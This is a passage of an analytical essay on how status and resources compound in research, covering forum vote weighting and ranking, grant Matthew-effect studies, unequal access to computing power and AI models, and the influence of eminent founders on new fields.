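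Evidence from economics suggests that a paper's position in a list affects how much attention it gets. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a weekly list of new working papers in an order unrelated to their quality. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found that the paper listed first was about 30 per cent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited.

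Haque and Ginsparg found in *Last but not Least* (2010) that papers near the end of arXiv's daily list, like those near the top, gained readers and citations. A second arXiv page showed the papers in reverse order, and about 85 per cent of computer scientists who read the lists on the web used that page, so many of them would have seen the last paper first.

### How the forums rank posts

Much discussion of AI safety takes place on LessWrong, a site founded in 2009 by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety researchers. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, but has a second score that counts only votes from people who can vote on the Alignment Forum. Researchers also post on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Academic citation counts usually omit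 these posts, so votes are one of the few visible measures of how readers received them.

The points that a post or comment earns are called *karma*, and a user's karma is the total from everything they have written. Users with more karma have more powerful votes. Readers can also choose between a normal vote and a strong one. A table maintained by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors gives the weights, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same ones. Some of them are:

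| User's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

LessWrong's developers argue that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than newcomers. This may keep visitors from taking over the voting when a post becomes popular elsewhere. *Revisiting the karma system* objects that the users with the most karma are the most active and committed, that they may already think alike, and that heavier votes multiply their influence.

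The table suggests that feedback between karma and voting power is slow. A user with 10,000 karma needs another 15,000 to gain one more point of strong-vote power. But the gap between newcomers and established users is large, since one strong vote from the user with 10,000 karma can cancel nine newcomers' votes. How much this gap matters depends on how often people use strong votes. Authors' votes for their own posts also count, so an established author's post can start with a higher score than a newcomer's.

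LessWrong's developers say that their list of latest posts uses the same formula as Hacker News, a technology news site. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives the Hacker News code, which apart from some penalties amounts to

ranking score = (p − 1)^0.8 / (t + 2)^1.8

where p is the number of points and t is the post's age in hours. A post needs more and more points to keep its place as it gets older. LessWrong may use different constants, and it adjusts the results. By default, it gives extra weight to posts about rationality, a change its developers made when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. The EA Forum also combines karma with age.

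Moderators can override the votes. LessWrong's moderators select about three posts a week to feature on the front page and send to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Over half of the subscribers typically open the email. A moderator's decision may therefore increase a post's readership more than any vote.

### One heavy vote

Suppose that Adler and Brandt publish equally good posts at the same time, and that each has 5 points after an hour. A user with 10,000 karma then gives Adler's post a strong upvote, which raises it to 14. With the Hacker News constants, the ranking scores are

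Adler: 13^0.8 / 3^1.8 ≈ 1.08

Brandt: 4^0.8 / 3^1.8 ≈ 0.42

Suppose also that a post gains one point an hour while it is on the front page and nothing afterwards. If Brandt's post drops off after 24 hours, it ends with 28 points and a ranking score of about 0.04. Adler's post takes about 29 and a half hours to fall to the same score, and by then it has 42 points. The strong vote gave Adler nine points directly, and the longer stay on the front page gave him about five more.

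The example so far assumes that a post's score does not influence how readers vote. If Adler's higher score also leads more of them to vote for his post, so that it gains 1.3 points an hour instead of one, the post stays on the front page for about 34 hours and ends with 57 points, twice as many as Brandt's.

Without herding, Adler's post would have ended with the same 42 points even if the strong vote had come in the 23rd hour. When readers herd, an early vote raises the final score more than a late one because the higher score has longer to influence them. An early vote also has a larger effect if posts near the top of the front page get more readers than those near the bottom, which the example leaves out.

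Nobody seems to have published an experiment like Muchnik and colleagues' on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, so the size of the effect of early votes there is unknown. The effect of an author's name is also unknown. A commenter on *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* remarks that posts with hundreds of points often seem to come from well-known figures or repeat favourite themes. This is only an impression, and well-known authors may also write better posts. A forum could measure the effect of early votes by adding random votes to new posts, and the effect of names by hiding them from some readers.

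### Giving old posts a second chance

LessWrong's developers have tried to make the site depend less on what happens in a post's first days. They announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that half of the posts on the default front page would come from a recommendation system, and that half of those recommendations would be more than a year old. An early version of the system raised the click rate on posts by 20 to 30 per cent, but did so by recommending posts with sensational titles. The developers reduced this problem by rotating the recommendations and requiring more old posts. However, readers vote much less on old posts, so a post that got few votes when it was new may gain readers without gaining much karma.

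The site also holds an annual review, which began in 2019 with posts from 2018. Users nominate posts from the year before, write reviews of them and vote on which were most valuable. By then they can ask whether a post's claims held up and whether anyone used its ideas. In the first review, each voter had a limited number of points, so strong support for one post left fewer points for others.

The review can lower the standing of a post that was popular only for a week, but it is less likely to raise that of one hardly anyone read. Suppose Adler's post had 1,000 readers and Brandt's equally good post had 100, and that one reader in a thousand remembers a post well enough to nominate it. Adler's post then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one nomination, and Brandt's has about a 10 per cent chance. Voters also come from the same community that gave the original scores, and they may remember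 which posts scored highly.

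## How one grant leads to the next

A grant can help a researcher more directly than a high place on a forum's front page, because it pays for assistants and time, and the next panel will see it on the researcher's record. People who win one grant win later ones more often, but this may be because they are better researchers. To find out whether the first grant itself helps, researchers compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

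### Comparing applicants near the line

Suppose a funder ranks a hundred proposals and has money for ten. Adler comes tenth and Brandt eleventh, so only he gets a grant, although the panel thought their proposals nearly equal. If the scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a point, and Adler's score is a tenth of a point higher, the chance that his proposal is better is at most about 56 per cent. Across many competitions, people just above the funding cutoff should therefore closely resemble people just below it, so if their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

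This is a *near-threshold comparison*, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the decision. The assumption fails if officials can lift a promising applicant over the line, or if the comparison includes people too far from it. Researchers can partly check it by comparing the two groups' earlier records, which should be similar. There should also be no sudden gap in later outcomes between the applicants ranked eighth and ninth, since both won. Even a sound comparison measures only a grant's effect on people near the line, and the applicant ranked ninetieth might have responded quite differently.

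### Narrow winners in the Netherlands

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists. Its early-career grants are worth €250,000 and go to the highest-scoring applicants in each competition. Of the applicants who won by one or two places, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10 per cent of those who lost by one or two places. This rate did not differ significantly between any other neighbouring ranks, which supports the view that the early-career grant caused the gap.

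Bol and colleagues then added up what the applicants received from four large Dutch and European grant schemes. After eight years, even without counting the first grant, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 on average. The narrow winners were also more likely to have become full professors by 2018 (28 per cent, against 19 per cent).

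Part of the gap arose because only 40 per cent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that emigration and departures from academia did not explain the difference. The figures imply that about 44 per cent of the winners who applied were successful, compared with only 25 per cent of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same 25 per cent rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won instead of 10 per cent, which would have closed only about a third of the gap.

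The winners' higher success rate could mean that panels favoured applicants who already had a grant, or that the money had led to better research. The second explanation has little support, because applicants just above the funding line did not have markedly more publications or citations in the years after the decision than those just below it. But Bol and colleagues acknowledge that the winners may have used their extra time to write better proposals.

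A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), also found little effect on research output. It compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists. Overall, the winners neither published more nor received more citations. Winning was associated with more citations for women but not for men, though the estimates are too imprecise to be confident that the sexes differ. The study is weaker evidence than the Dutch one because it adjusted for applicants' recorded characteristics instead of comparing applicants near the funding cutoff, and the panel may have seen merits in the proposals that those records don't show.

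### Near misses who persisted

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that some junior scientists who were rejected for a grant did better than the winners, although rejected applicants should fall behind if grants lead to more grants. The scientists had all applied for an R01, a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worth $1.3 million over five years on average. In the sample, 561 applicants had narrowly won and 623 had narrowly missed.

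Narrowly missing an NIH grant made a scientist about 13 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH system. But the near misses who kept applying published as many papers as the winners, and their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the top 5 per cent in their field by citations, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers. A similar gap persisted for another five years. The near misses received $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners in the first five years, but about the same amount in the next five.

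Wang and colleagues suggest that failure can teach researchers something or strengthen their resolve. The near misses could also have done better because the weaker ones gave up, leaving a stronger group behind. To test this, they removed the least successful winners until the same proportion of each group remained, and the near misses were still ahead. New collaborators, topics or universities did not explain their advantage either.

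### Repeating both studies with six funders

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues (2025) tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom.

| Applicants compared | Early winners who later won again | Early losers who later won |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch programme, near the line | 26% | 10% |
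| Six funders, all applicants | 26% | 15% |
| Six funders, near the line | 20% | 18% |

Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants disappears near the funding line, so it probably reflects differences that existed before the first decision. Traag and colleagues report a p-value of 0.087 for the remaining gap, which in their Bayesian analysis means about a 9 per cent chance that early winners were no more likely than losers to win later. An effect is likely, but it is far smaller than in the Netherlands.

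The funding line was also less clear, because most of these funders have panels that discuss the scores before deciding. Traag and colleagues therefore had to estimate where the line was and compare the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. If panels tended to pick the better of two proposals with similar scores, even the small gap between the groups overstates the effect of funding.

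Results varied widely between funders. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 46 per cent of early winners in Luxembourg won a later grant, compared with 14 per cent of early losers, but at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research 50 per cent of early losers won one, compared with 38 per cent of early winners. For most funders, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The Research on Research Institute, which ran the study, overstated these results when it announced in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* that the effect appeared across all funders and countries.

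Traag and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each applicant's quality from citations and review scores, so that they could include applicants far from the funding line. An applicant of average inferred quality had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after winning, and a 29 per cent chance after losing. Winning did not consistently raise the next proposal's review scores, and under some assumptions it lowered them slightly.

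If the model is right, early grants produce cumulative advantage without much of a Matthew effect, because earlier losers submitted fewer proposals while reviewers gave earlier winners no extra credit for comparable ones. This is why both teams suggest telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came. However, the model tests for favouritism only in review scores, so it would not detect a panel's preference for earlier winners in the final decision. Such a preference might help explain why Dutch winners succeeded more often when they applied.

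The journal *eLife* published the unrevised preprint by Traag and colleagues with three reviews. One reviewer asked why the study followed people only within a single funder. A scientist who was rejected in Austria and then won a European grant would appear to have given up, which would exaggerate the effect. Wang and colleagues checked for this among the American near misses and found no sign that those applicants had made up the difference with money from other funders. In a new field with only one or two funders, rejected applicants may have nowhere else to apply.

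Another reviewer pointed out that the model doesn't account for new fields emerging or funders choosing to move into them. If a funder becomes interested in Adler's topic, he may win two grants for that reason, and the model could wrongly attribute the second to his having won the first.

### Why rejected researchers may look stronger

The replication also found the pattern that Wang and colleagues had reported. Among applicants near the line who applied again five years later, the papers that early losers published between their two applications eventually received 6.35 times the average number of citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for early winners. But the difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including those who never applied again. This suggests that rejection affected who applied again more than how good their research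 was.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and that research goes well for half of each group whatever the panel decides. Sixty winners apply again, regardless of how their research went, so 30 have done well. Fifty near misses apply again, mostly those with good results, so 40 have done well. Among people who reapply, the near misses appear more successful, at 80 per cent against 50 per cent, even though rejection did not improve anyone's work.

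Wang and colleagues' test would not detect the problem. Removing the ten least successful winners leaves 30 who did well and 20 who did not, so the near misses are still ahead by 80 per cent to 60. Wang and colleagues did find that the near misses and winners who persisted had similar records before the decision, so the persistent near misses had probably not been better all along. But they may have persisted because their research went well afterwards.

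One of the *eLife* reviewers thought the evidence against a general benefit from failure was even stronger than Traag and colleagues claimed, because the result seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Another noted that many early-career awards require a new line of research, which may take time to attract citations. Winners could therefore fall behind for a few years even if rejection did not help the near misses. Traag and colleagues say the near misses' advantage disappears over ten years at every funder, but the same reviewer asked to see those results. Selection seems the most likely explanation, though it is unproven for the American scientists, whose advantage did last ten years.

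### How concentrated grant money is

Even a small advantage could matter if it recurs in every competition. NIH grant money has become more concentrated over the long run, though not continuously. The top tenth of grant winners received 32 per cent of the money in 1985, 40 per cent in 2010 and 37 per cent in 2015, according to Science's *Relatively few NIH grantees get lion's share of agency's funding* (2017).

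*Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021) found that the top 1 per cent of investigators received 8.3 per cent of research project money in 1995 and 10.8 per cent in 2019, although inequality had fallen a little since 2017. In 2020, the top 1 per cent were 349 people with median funding of $4.8 million, compared with $0.4 million for everyone else. The paper's tables also imply that the proportion of investigators with at least three grants rose from about 4 per cent in 1995 to 11 per cent in 2020. Funding was even more unequal among institutions, with a tenth of them receiving about 70 per cent of the money.

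Denmark has seen a similar trend. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, by Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, describes how biomedical research funding there has become more concentrated, both on individual researchers and on topics.

Most of the American inequality is between people at the same career stage, so seniority explains little of it. The contribution of earlier grants is harder to determine. In the Dutch study, the €180,000 gap in later funding between applicants just above and just below the funding line was 40 per cent of the gap between the best- and worst-ranked applicants. Bol and colleagues concluded that the Matthew effect plays a dominant role in funding inequality. The gap at the funding line was much smaller in the replication, so it is doubtful that their conclusion holds for other funders.

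### What larger grants produce

Concentrating funding might still be worthwhile if the best-funded researchers made better use of each extra dollar. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 19 studies that compared grant size with research performance, usually measured by papers or citations. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no gain, worse results, or gains that levelled off or shrank above a certain size. The other two found better performance with larger grants but did not check whether the gains diminished.

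The funding level at which returns fall varies widely. At one NIH institute, laboratories with more than about $300,000 gained only modestly from additional money, and those with more than about $750,000 produced less. In a study of mental health research, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million. Most of the evidence comes from North America and biomedicine, and the review covers only work up to March 2018.

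Funders often give large grants to researchers with strong records, which should make the grants look more productive than they are. Weak returns despite this bias are therefore stronger evidence that large grants are inefficient. But large grants often pay for equipment or clinical trials, and one expensive trial may be worth more than several cheap papers.

Diminishing returns also do not prove that funders should spread money more widely. Suppose Adler writes six papers with his first grant and two more with a second. Giving the second grant to Brandt instead would increase the total only if she wrote more than two papers with it. The Dutch results suggest she might not add many, since applicants who narrowly won published no more than those who narrowly lost. But some of the losers probably had other money, and a grant might make far more difference to a researcher who has none.

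## Unequal access to computing power and models

In machine learning, a researcher may be unable to run an experiment without a grant. Modern AI systems learn and run on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest experiments need thousands of them. Unlike status, which affects how people judge a researcher's work, access to GPUs affects the work itself. Even reviewers who saw no names might prefer the paper with the larger experiment, and that preference might be justified.

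### More attempts and a better record

Suppose Adler and Brandt have moved into machine learning. Adler has 64 GPUs and Brandt has 4. Testing an idea takes 512 GPU-days, so Adler needs 8 days per idea and Brandt needs 128. He can therefore test 16 ideas while she tests one. If each idea has a 10 per cent chance of working, Adler has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in those 128 days, compared with Brandt's 10 per cent, although their ideas are equally good.

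A panel that allocates computing time then looks at Adler's and Brandt's results and gives Adler more GPUs. This is cumulative advantage without a Matthew effect, since everyone has judged the papers correctly. The panel goes wrong only if it takes Adler's successes as a sign of better ideas and ignores how many ideas his GPUs let him test. If Adler's status also brings his papers more readers than they deserve, the extra credit can speed up the process by helping him get still more GPUs. Anonymous review could remove that extra credit, but Brandt would still have only 4 GPUs.

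### From universities to companies

The gap widened after 2012, when a program trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. The program used deep learning, in which networks of artificial neurons learn patterns from large datasets, and other researchers quickly adopted the method. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had hardly affected, to estimate how many AI papers each kind of institution would have published without deep learning.

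Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer than the estimate, and those ranked 301st to 500th published 5 fewer, though both groups may still have published more than they did before 2012.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split partly to computing power, because the large firms published most heavily in deep learning. But the same firms also had private datasets and were hiring professors away from universities, so the study shows more clearly that deep learning changed who publishes than that computing power was the reason. Hardware costs were certainly a barrier to some work. By one estimate, training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost $35 million, more than a third of the annual budget of the world's largest robotics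 laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon University.

The firms collaborated mainly with elite universities. A university's prestige, or the skill behind it, can therefore help its researchers get access to a company's hardware. Such access may now be rare. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, found fewer collaborations between universities and companies than expected.

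Companies dominate the building of large models even more than they dominate conferences. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing power for their time. University laboratories built about 65 per cent of this top quarter in the early 2010s but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies without university partners built 81 per cent.

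A model could count as notable because it had many citations, so a famous laboratory's name may have helped some models into the data, but this can hardly explain so large a fall. Some of the fall may reflect choice. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is more varied and often needs little computing power. But universities also lacked the money for large GPU clusters and the engineers to run them. At NeurIPS in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

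Universities have not recovered their position since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable models at over 90 per cent. That figure covers models of every size, so it isn't directly comparable with the series that reached 81 per cent in 2022.

### Shared datasets and popular topics

Machine learning researchers usually compare their methods on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring results. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used data from Papers with Code to measure how evenly researchers spread their work across datasets. For each of 133 tasks, such as recognising faces, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the task's size and age, and the median reached 0.60. The rise was weaker in language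 research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Koch and colleagues suggest that this is a Matthew effect, in which successful benchmarks and the elite institutions behind them gain outsized standing. But a dataset also becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can compare their results, so researchers might all choose the same one even if they didn't know who made it. Sharing a dataset also helps Brandt, who could not afford to build a large one herself.

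The drawback is that a few institutions influence which problems everyone works on. Of the eight leading datasets in face recognition, four had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. It gives no trend, so it is unclear whether this concentration has kept rising since 2020.

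Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers on arXiv into topics and measured how varied those topics were. On most of their measures, variety grew strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017, which suggests stagnation more than a clear narrowing. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than the rest.

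A group that works on few topics can make a field more or less varied, depending on which topics it chooses. Suppose universities publish 80 papers, spread evenly over four topics, so the effective number of topics is 4. If companies then publish 20 papers on a fifth topic, the effective number rises to 5, but if all 20 are on one of the original four, it falls to about 3.6. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, ethics and health. Deep learning was already popular, so this looks more like the second case, where variety falls.

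*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that computer science as a whole began converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI well before 2022, and that the convergence has been slightly slower since 2021. Computer science can become less varied simply because more of its researchers work on AI, so this finding doesn't show that AI research itself has narrowed.

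### How much hardware helps a paper

Computing power seems to matter less to a paper's success than the example of Adler and Brandt implies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares computing power with citations for 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. It measures computing power by the peak speed of the most powerful set of GPUs that each paper reported. Between 2020 and 2023, the top 20 per cent of papers by this measure had 84 to 90 per cent of the total GPU capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

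Among papers on the same topic from the same year, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. On another citation ranking, the difference was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

Reputation seems to explain little of the link. In a slightly smaller sample, adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, their experience and their institution's visibility reduced the gain only from 3.1 points to 2.7. Other differences between well-equipped and poorly equipped groups, such as the number of engineers, could still explain the link.

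The small gain probably understates how much a lack of GPUs holds a researcher back. Chen and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, but the most powerful hardware was concentrated in popular topics such as language modelling. If Brandt switches to a less popular topic because she can't afford the experiments, the comparison misses this loss. It also leaves out papers that nobody could afford to write or that the conferences rejected. Only 39 per cent of papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and those details don't show how long the GPUs ran.

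Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Among the papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. These counts may be too low, because 65 of the 140 papers that could be checked against a survey of their authors had used more GPUs than reported, in some cases for experiments that the authors left out.

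Hao and colleagues also write that greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences. Only one of them, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers, so the data cannot support this claim for the other seven. At ICLR, rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the distributions of GPU use for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

Four GPUs are often enough because most of this research uses models that someone else has already paid to pre-train. Pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous dataset, is the most expensive step. Only 13 per cent of the papers were about pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs. Most of the others adapted or tested existing models.

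### Public computing power

Governments can offer researchers computing time that their universities can't afford. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs. It began in January 2024 as a pilot that connected researchers with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to NSF, the pilot supported over 800 projects and had more than 25 private partners. Government Executive (2026) reports that the programme was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure.

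Bruch (2026) reports that the foundation awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR. According to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers management and coordination but not research or new equipment. The computing power must therefore come from elsewhere, including the private partners. The programme's legal position is also unsettled. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

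The award comes to $7 million a year, while Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training a widely used model at tens of millions of dollars or more. NAIRR can therefore help Brandt catch up with better-equipped universities, but not with the leading companies. It might not even help Brandt catch up with those universities if reviewers allocate computing time by past results, since those results partly depend on who had GPUs before.

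### What outsiders can study

Safety researchers outside the companies need access to models as well as GPUs, and the kind of access they need depends on the study. A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and examine its internal workings. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights. Other companies keep them secret and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to the model and receive its answers.

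| Study | Access it needs | Can an open-weight model replace a closed one? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model says or refuses to say | An API | Yes, unless the question is about one company's model |
| Checking whether further training removes a model's safeguards | The weights, or a company service that retrains the model | Usually |
| Tracing how a model arrives at its answers (*interpretability*) | The weights | Yes, if the findings carry over to stronger models |
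| Finding out how a behaviour arose during training | Training data and copies of the model saved along the way | Only if the developer has published these too |
| Auditing a company's safeguards for a model it has not released | The model and the company's internal records | No |

An outsider can do much safety research without a company's permission. Permission matters most for research on a particular closed model, which may be the most urgent research if that model is the most capable or has the most users. Companies let some outside evaluators test models before release, but the companies set the terms.

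Companies also publish less about how they build their models. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and the number of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have stopped disclosing such details for some systems, according to a United Nations University commentary. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on how much they disclose, and its average score fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary. This drop shows a decline in openness only if the index kept the same criteria and rated similar companies.

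Companies have good reasons to withhold weights. Once a company publishes them, anyone can try to train away the model's safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend third-party audits and *structured access*, in which approved outsiders can examine a model without receiving a copy.

Structured access would reduce the gap between companies and outsiders, but it could widen the gaps among outsiders. A company that can't easily tell whether an applicant is competent and discreet has reason to prefer a well-known one. Adler would then get access and publish findings that Brandt, without access, couldn't check. Those findings would improve his chances of getting access to the next model. A company might also deny access to its harshest critics, even well-known ones.

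### Cheaper models and open weights

An optimist could reply that the gap is closing without such schemes, because outsiders can use models that others have trained. There is good evidence that they do. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying models of this kind more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The most used models in Hao and colleagues' data were Meta's open-weight Llama family. *Deciphering Scientific Collaboration in Biomedical LLM Research* (2025) found that computer scientists at first wrote almost all the biomedical papers on language models, but that medical and other researchers have since begun to lead such work. It concludes that this research has become easier to enter.

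Ordinary researchers' hardware has also improved. Among the language papers that Chen and colleagues studied, median GPU capability rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. But Stanford HAI reports that the computing power used for notable models has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but it suggests that ordinary researchers have more computing power than before and are still falling further behind the companies.

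For some studies, only the absolute gain matters. If a small model already gives the flattering answers that a researcher wants to explain, she doesn't need the largest one. But if a dangerous ability appears only in the most capable models, better hardware will not help her study it until an open-weight model has it too. Suppose open-weight models are nine months behind the best closed ones. The average project in Hao and colleagues' survey took about five months, so by the end of a study of a new open-weight model, the best closed models would be about 14 months ahead of that model.

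Chen and colleagues argue that the divide increasingly depends on access to models, budgets for using them and openness about how they work, as well as on who owns GPUs. If a researcher relies on an API, the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat her experiment. She can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a model whose weights are published, but she still depends on a developer to publish the next model's weights. Besiroglu and colleagues list reasons why companies publish weights, such as attracting recruits and getting free testing from outsiders. Companies could become less willing to do so if the weights become more valuable to competitors or more dangerous to release.

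## What eminent founders do to a young field

Eminent founders can make a new field respectable and attract money and recruits. They may also decide which questions count as important and discourage anyone with a different approach. Researchers in the field may depend on its founders much as researchers who study other people's AI models depend on a few developers.

An eminent founder can enlarge a field and also concentrate it on one approach. Suppose that without Adler, an eminent chemist, ten people would work on a new problem, five on each of two approaches. If Adler takes up the problem, 40 people work on it, and 34 of them follow his approach. The other approach's share falls from half to 15 per cent, but it has six researchers instead of five. If 38 people had followed Adler, the other approach would have had only two. Concentration alone therefore can't show whether a founder has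 helped or harmed the alternatives, because that depends on how many people would have worked on them otherwise.

### Topics that grow after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi examined what happens to a research topic when someone known for it wins a prize, in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021). They collected 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They matched each of the resulting 11,539 topics with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years.

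The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics the year after the prize. Ten years later, they had 40 per cent more papers, 37 per cent more newcomers and 47 per cent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper. Many of them would probably have become scientists anyway, so some of these topics' growth may have come from people who would otherwise have worked on other topics.

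Grants don't seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the number of grants stayed about the same after the prize. This suggests that eminence can attract recruits without attracting more money, at least in biomedicine.

However, Jin and colleagues describe the link between prizes and growth as non-causal. As with the HHMI appointments, the selectors may have recognised which work was more promising. Growth was greatest when the winner had started working on the topic recently, which could mean either that prizes draw more attention to new topics or that committees pick topics that are about to take off. Even if the prizes did cause growth, they did not do so reliably, since only about 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

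### Star scientists in early biotechnology

Founders may also have skills that hardly anyone else has. Biotechnology grew out of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's 1973 discovery of a way to splice genes. Zucker and Darby (1996) argue in *Star scientists and institutional transformation* that the most productive bioscientists had extraordinary scientific and commercial value for the next 10 to 15 years, when few people knew the new techniques.

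Zucker, Darby and Brewer, in *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, studied where and when American biotechnology companies started between 1976 and 1989. The number of star scientists in an area was a particularly important factor, and its effect could be separated from that of a great university nearby. After adjusting for the scientists, they found that areas with more venture capital firms had fewer new companies, so a lack of venture capital does not seem to explain why some areas produced few.

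The definition of a star makes cause and effect harder to separate. NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* counts 327 scientists as stars because, by 1990, they had reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting them. Most of the companies were founded well before 1990, so some scientists may have become stars partly because a local company supported their work. The number of companies also measures how an industry grew, not how many good ideas its scientists pursued.

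The stars' knowledge was valuable partly because they did not share it widely. *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* reports that they were especially protective of their ideas in the early years and tended to collaborate within their own institutions, which slowed the spread of the techniques. Companies therefore needed their own scientists to work with a star at the lab bench. A young chemist like Brandt, at a university without a star, would have had more trouble learning the methods, even if nobody meant to exclude her.

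### When a star dies

To find out whether eminent scientists keep others out of a field, researchers need to know what would happen without them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

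The economists used an algorithm to find papers similar in subject to each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, and treated each group as a subfield. They compared 3,076 such subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose stars had not died, and excluded the stars' own papers.

After stars died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to just under 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to nearly 97. The total would rise by about 5 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

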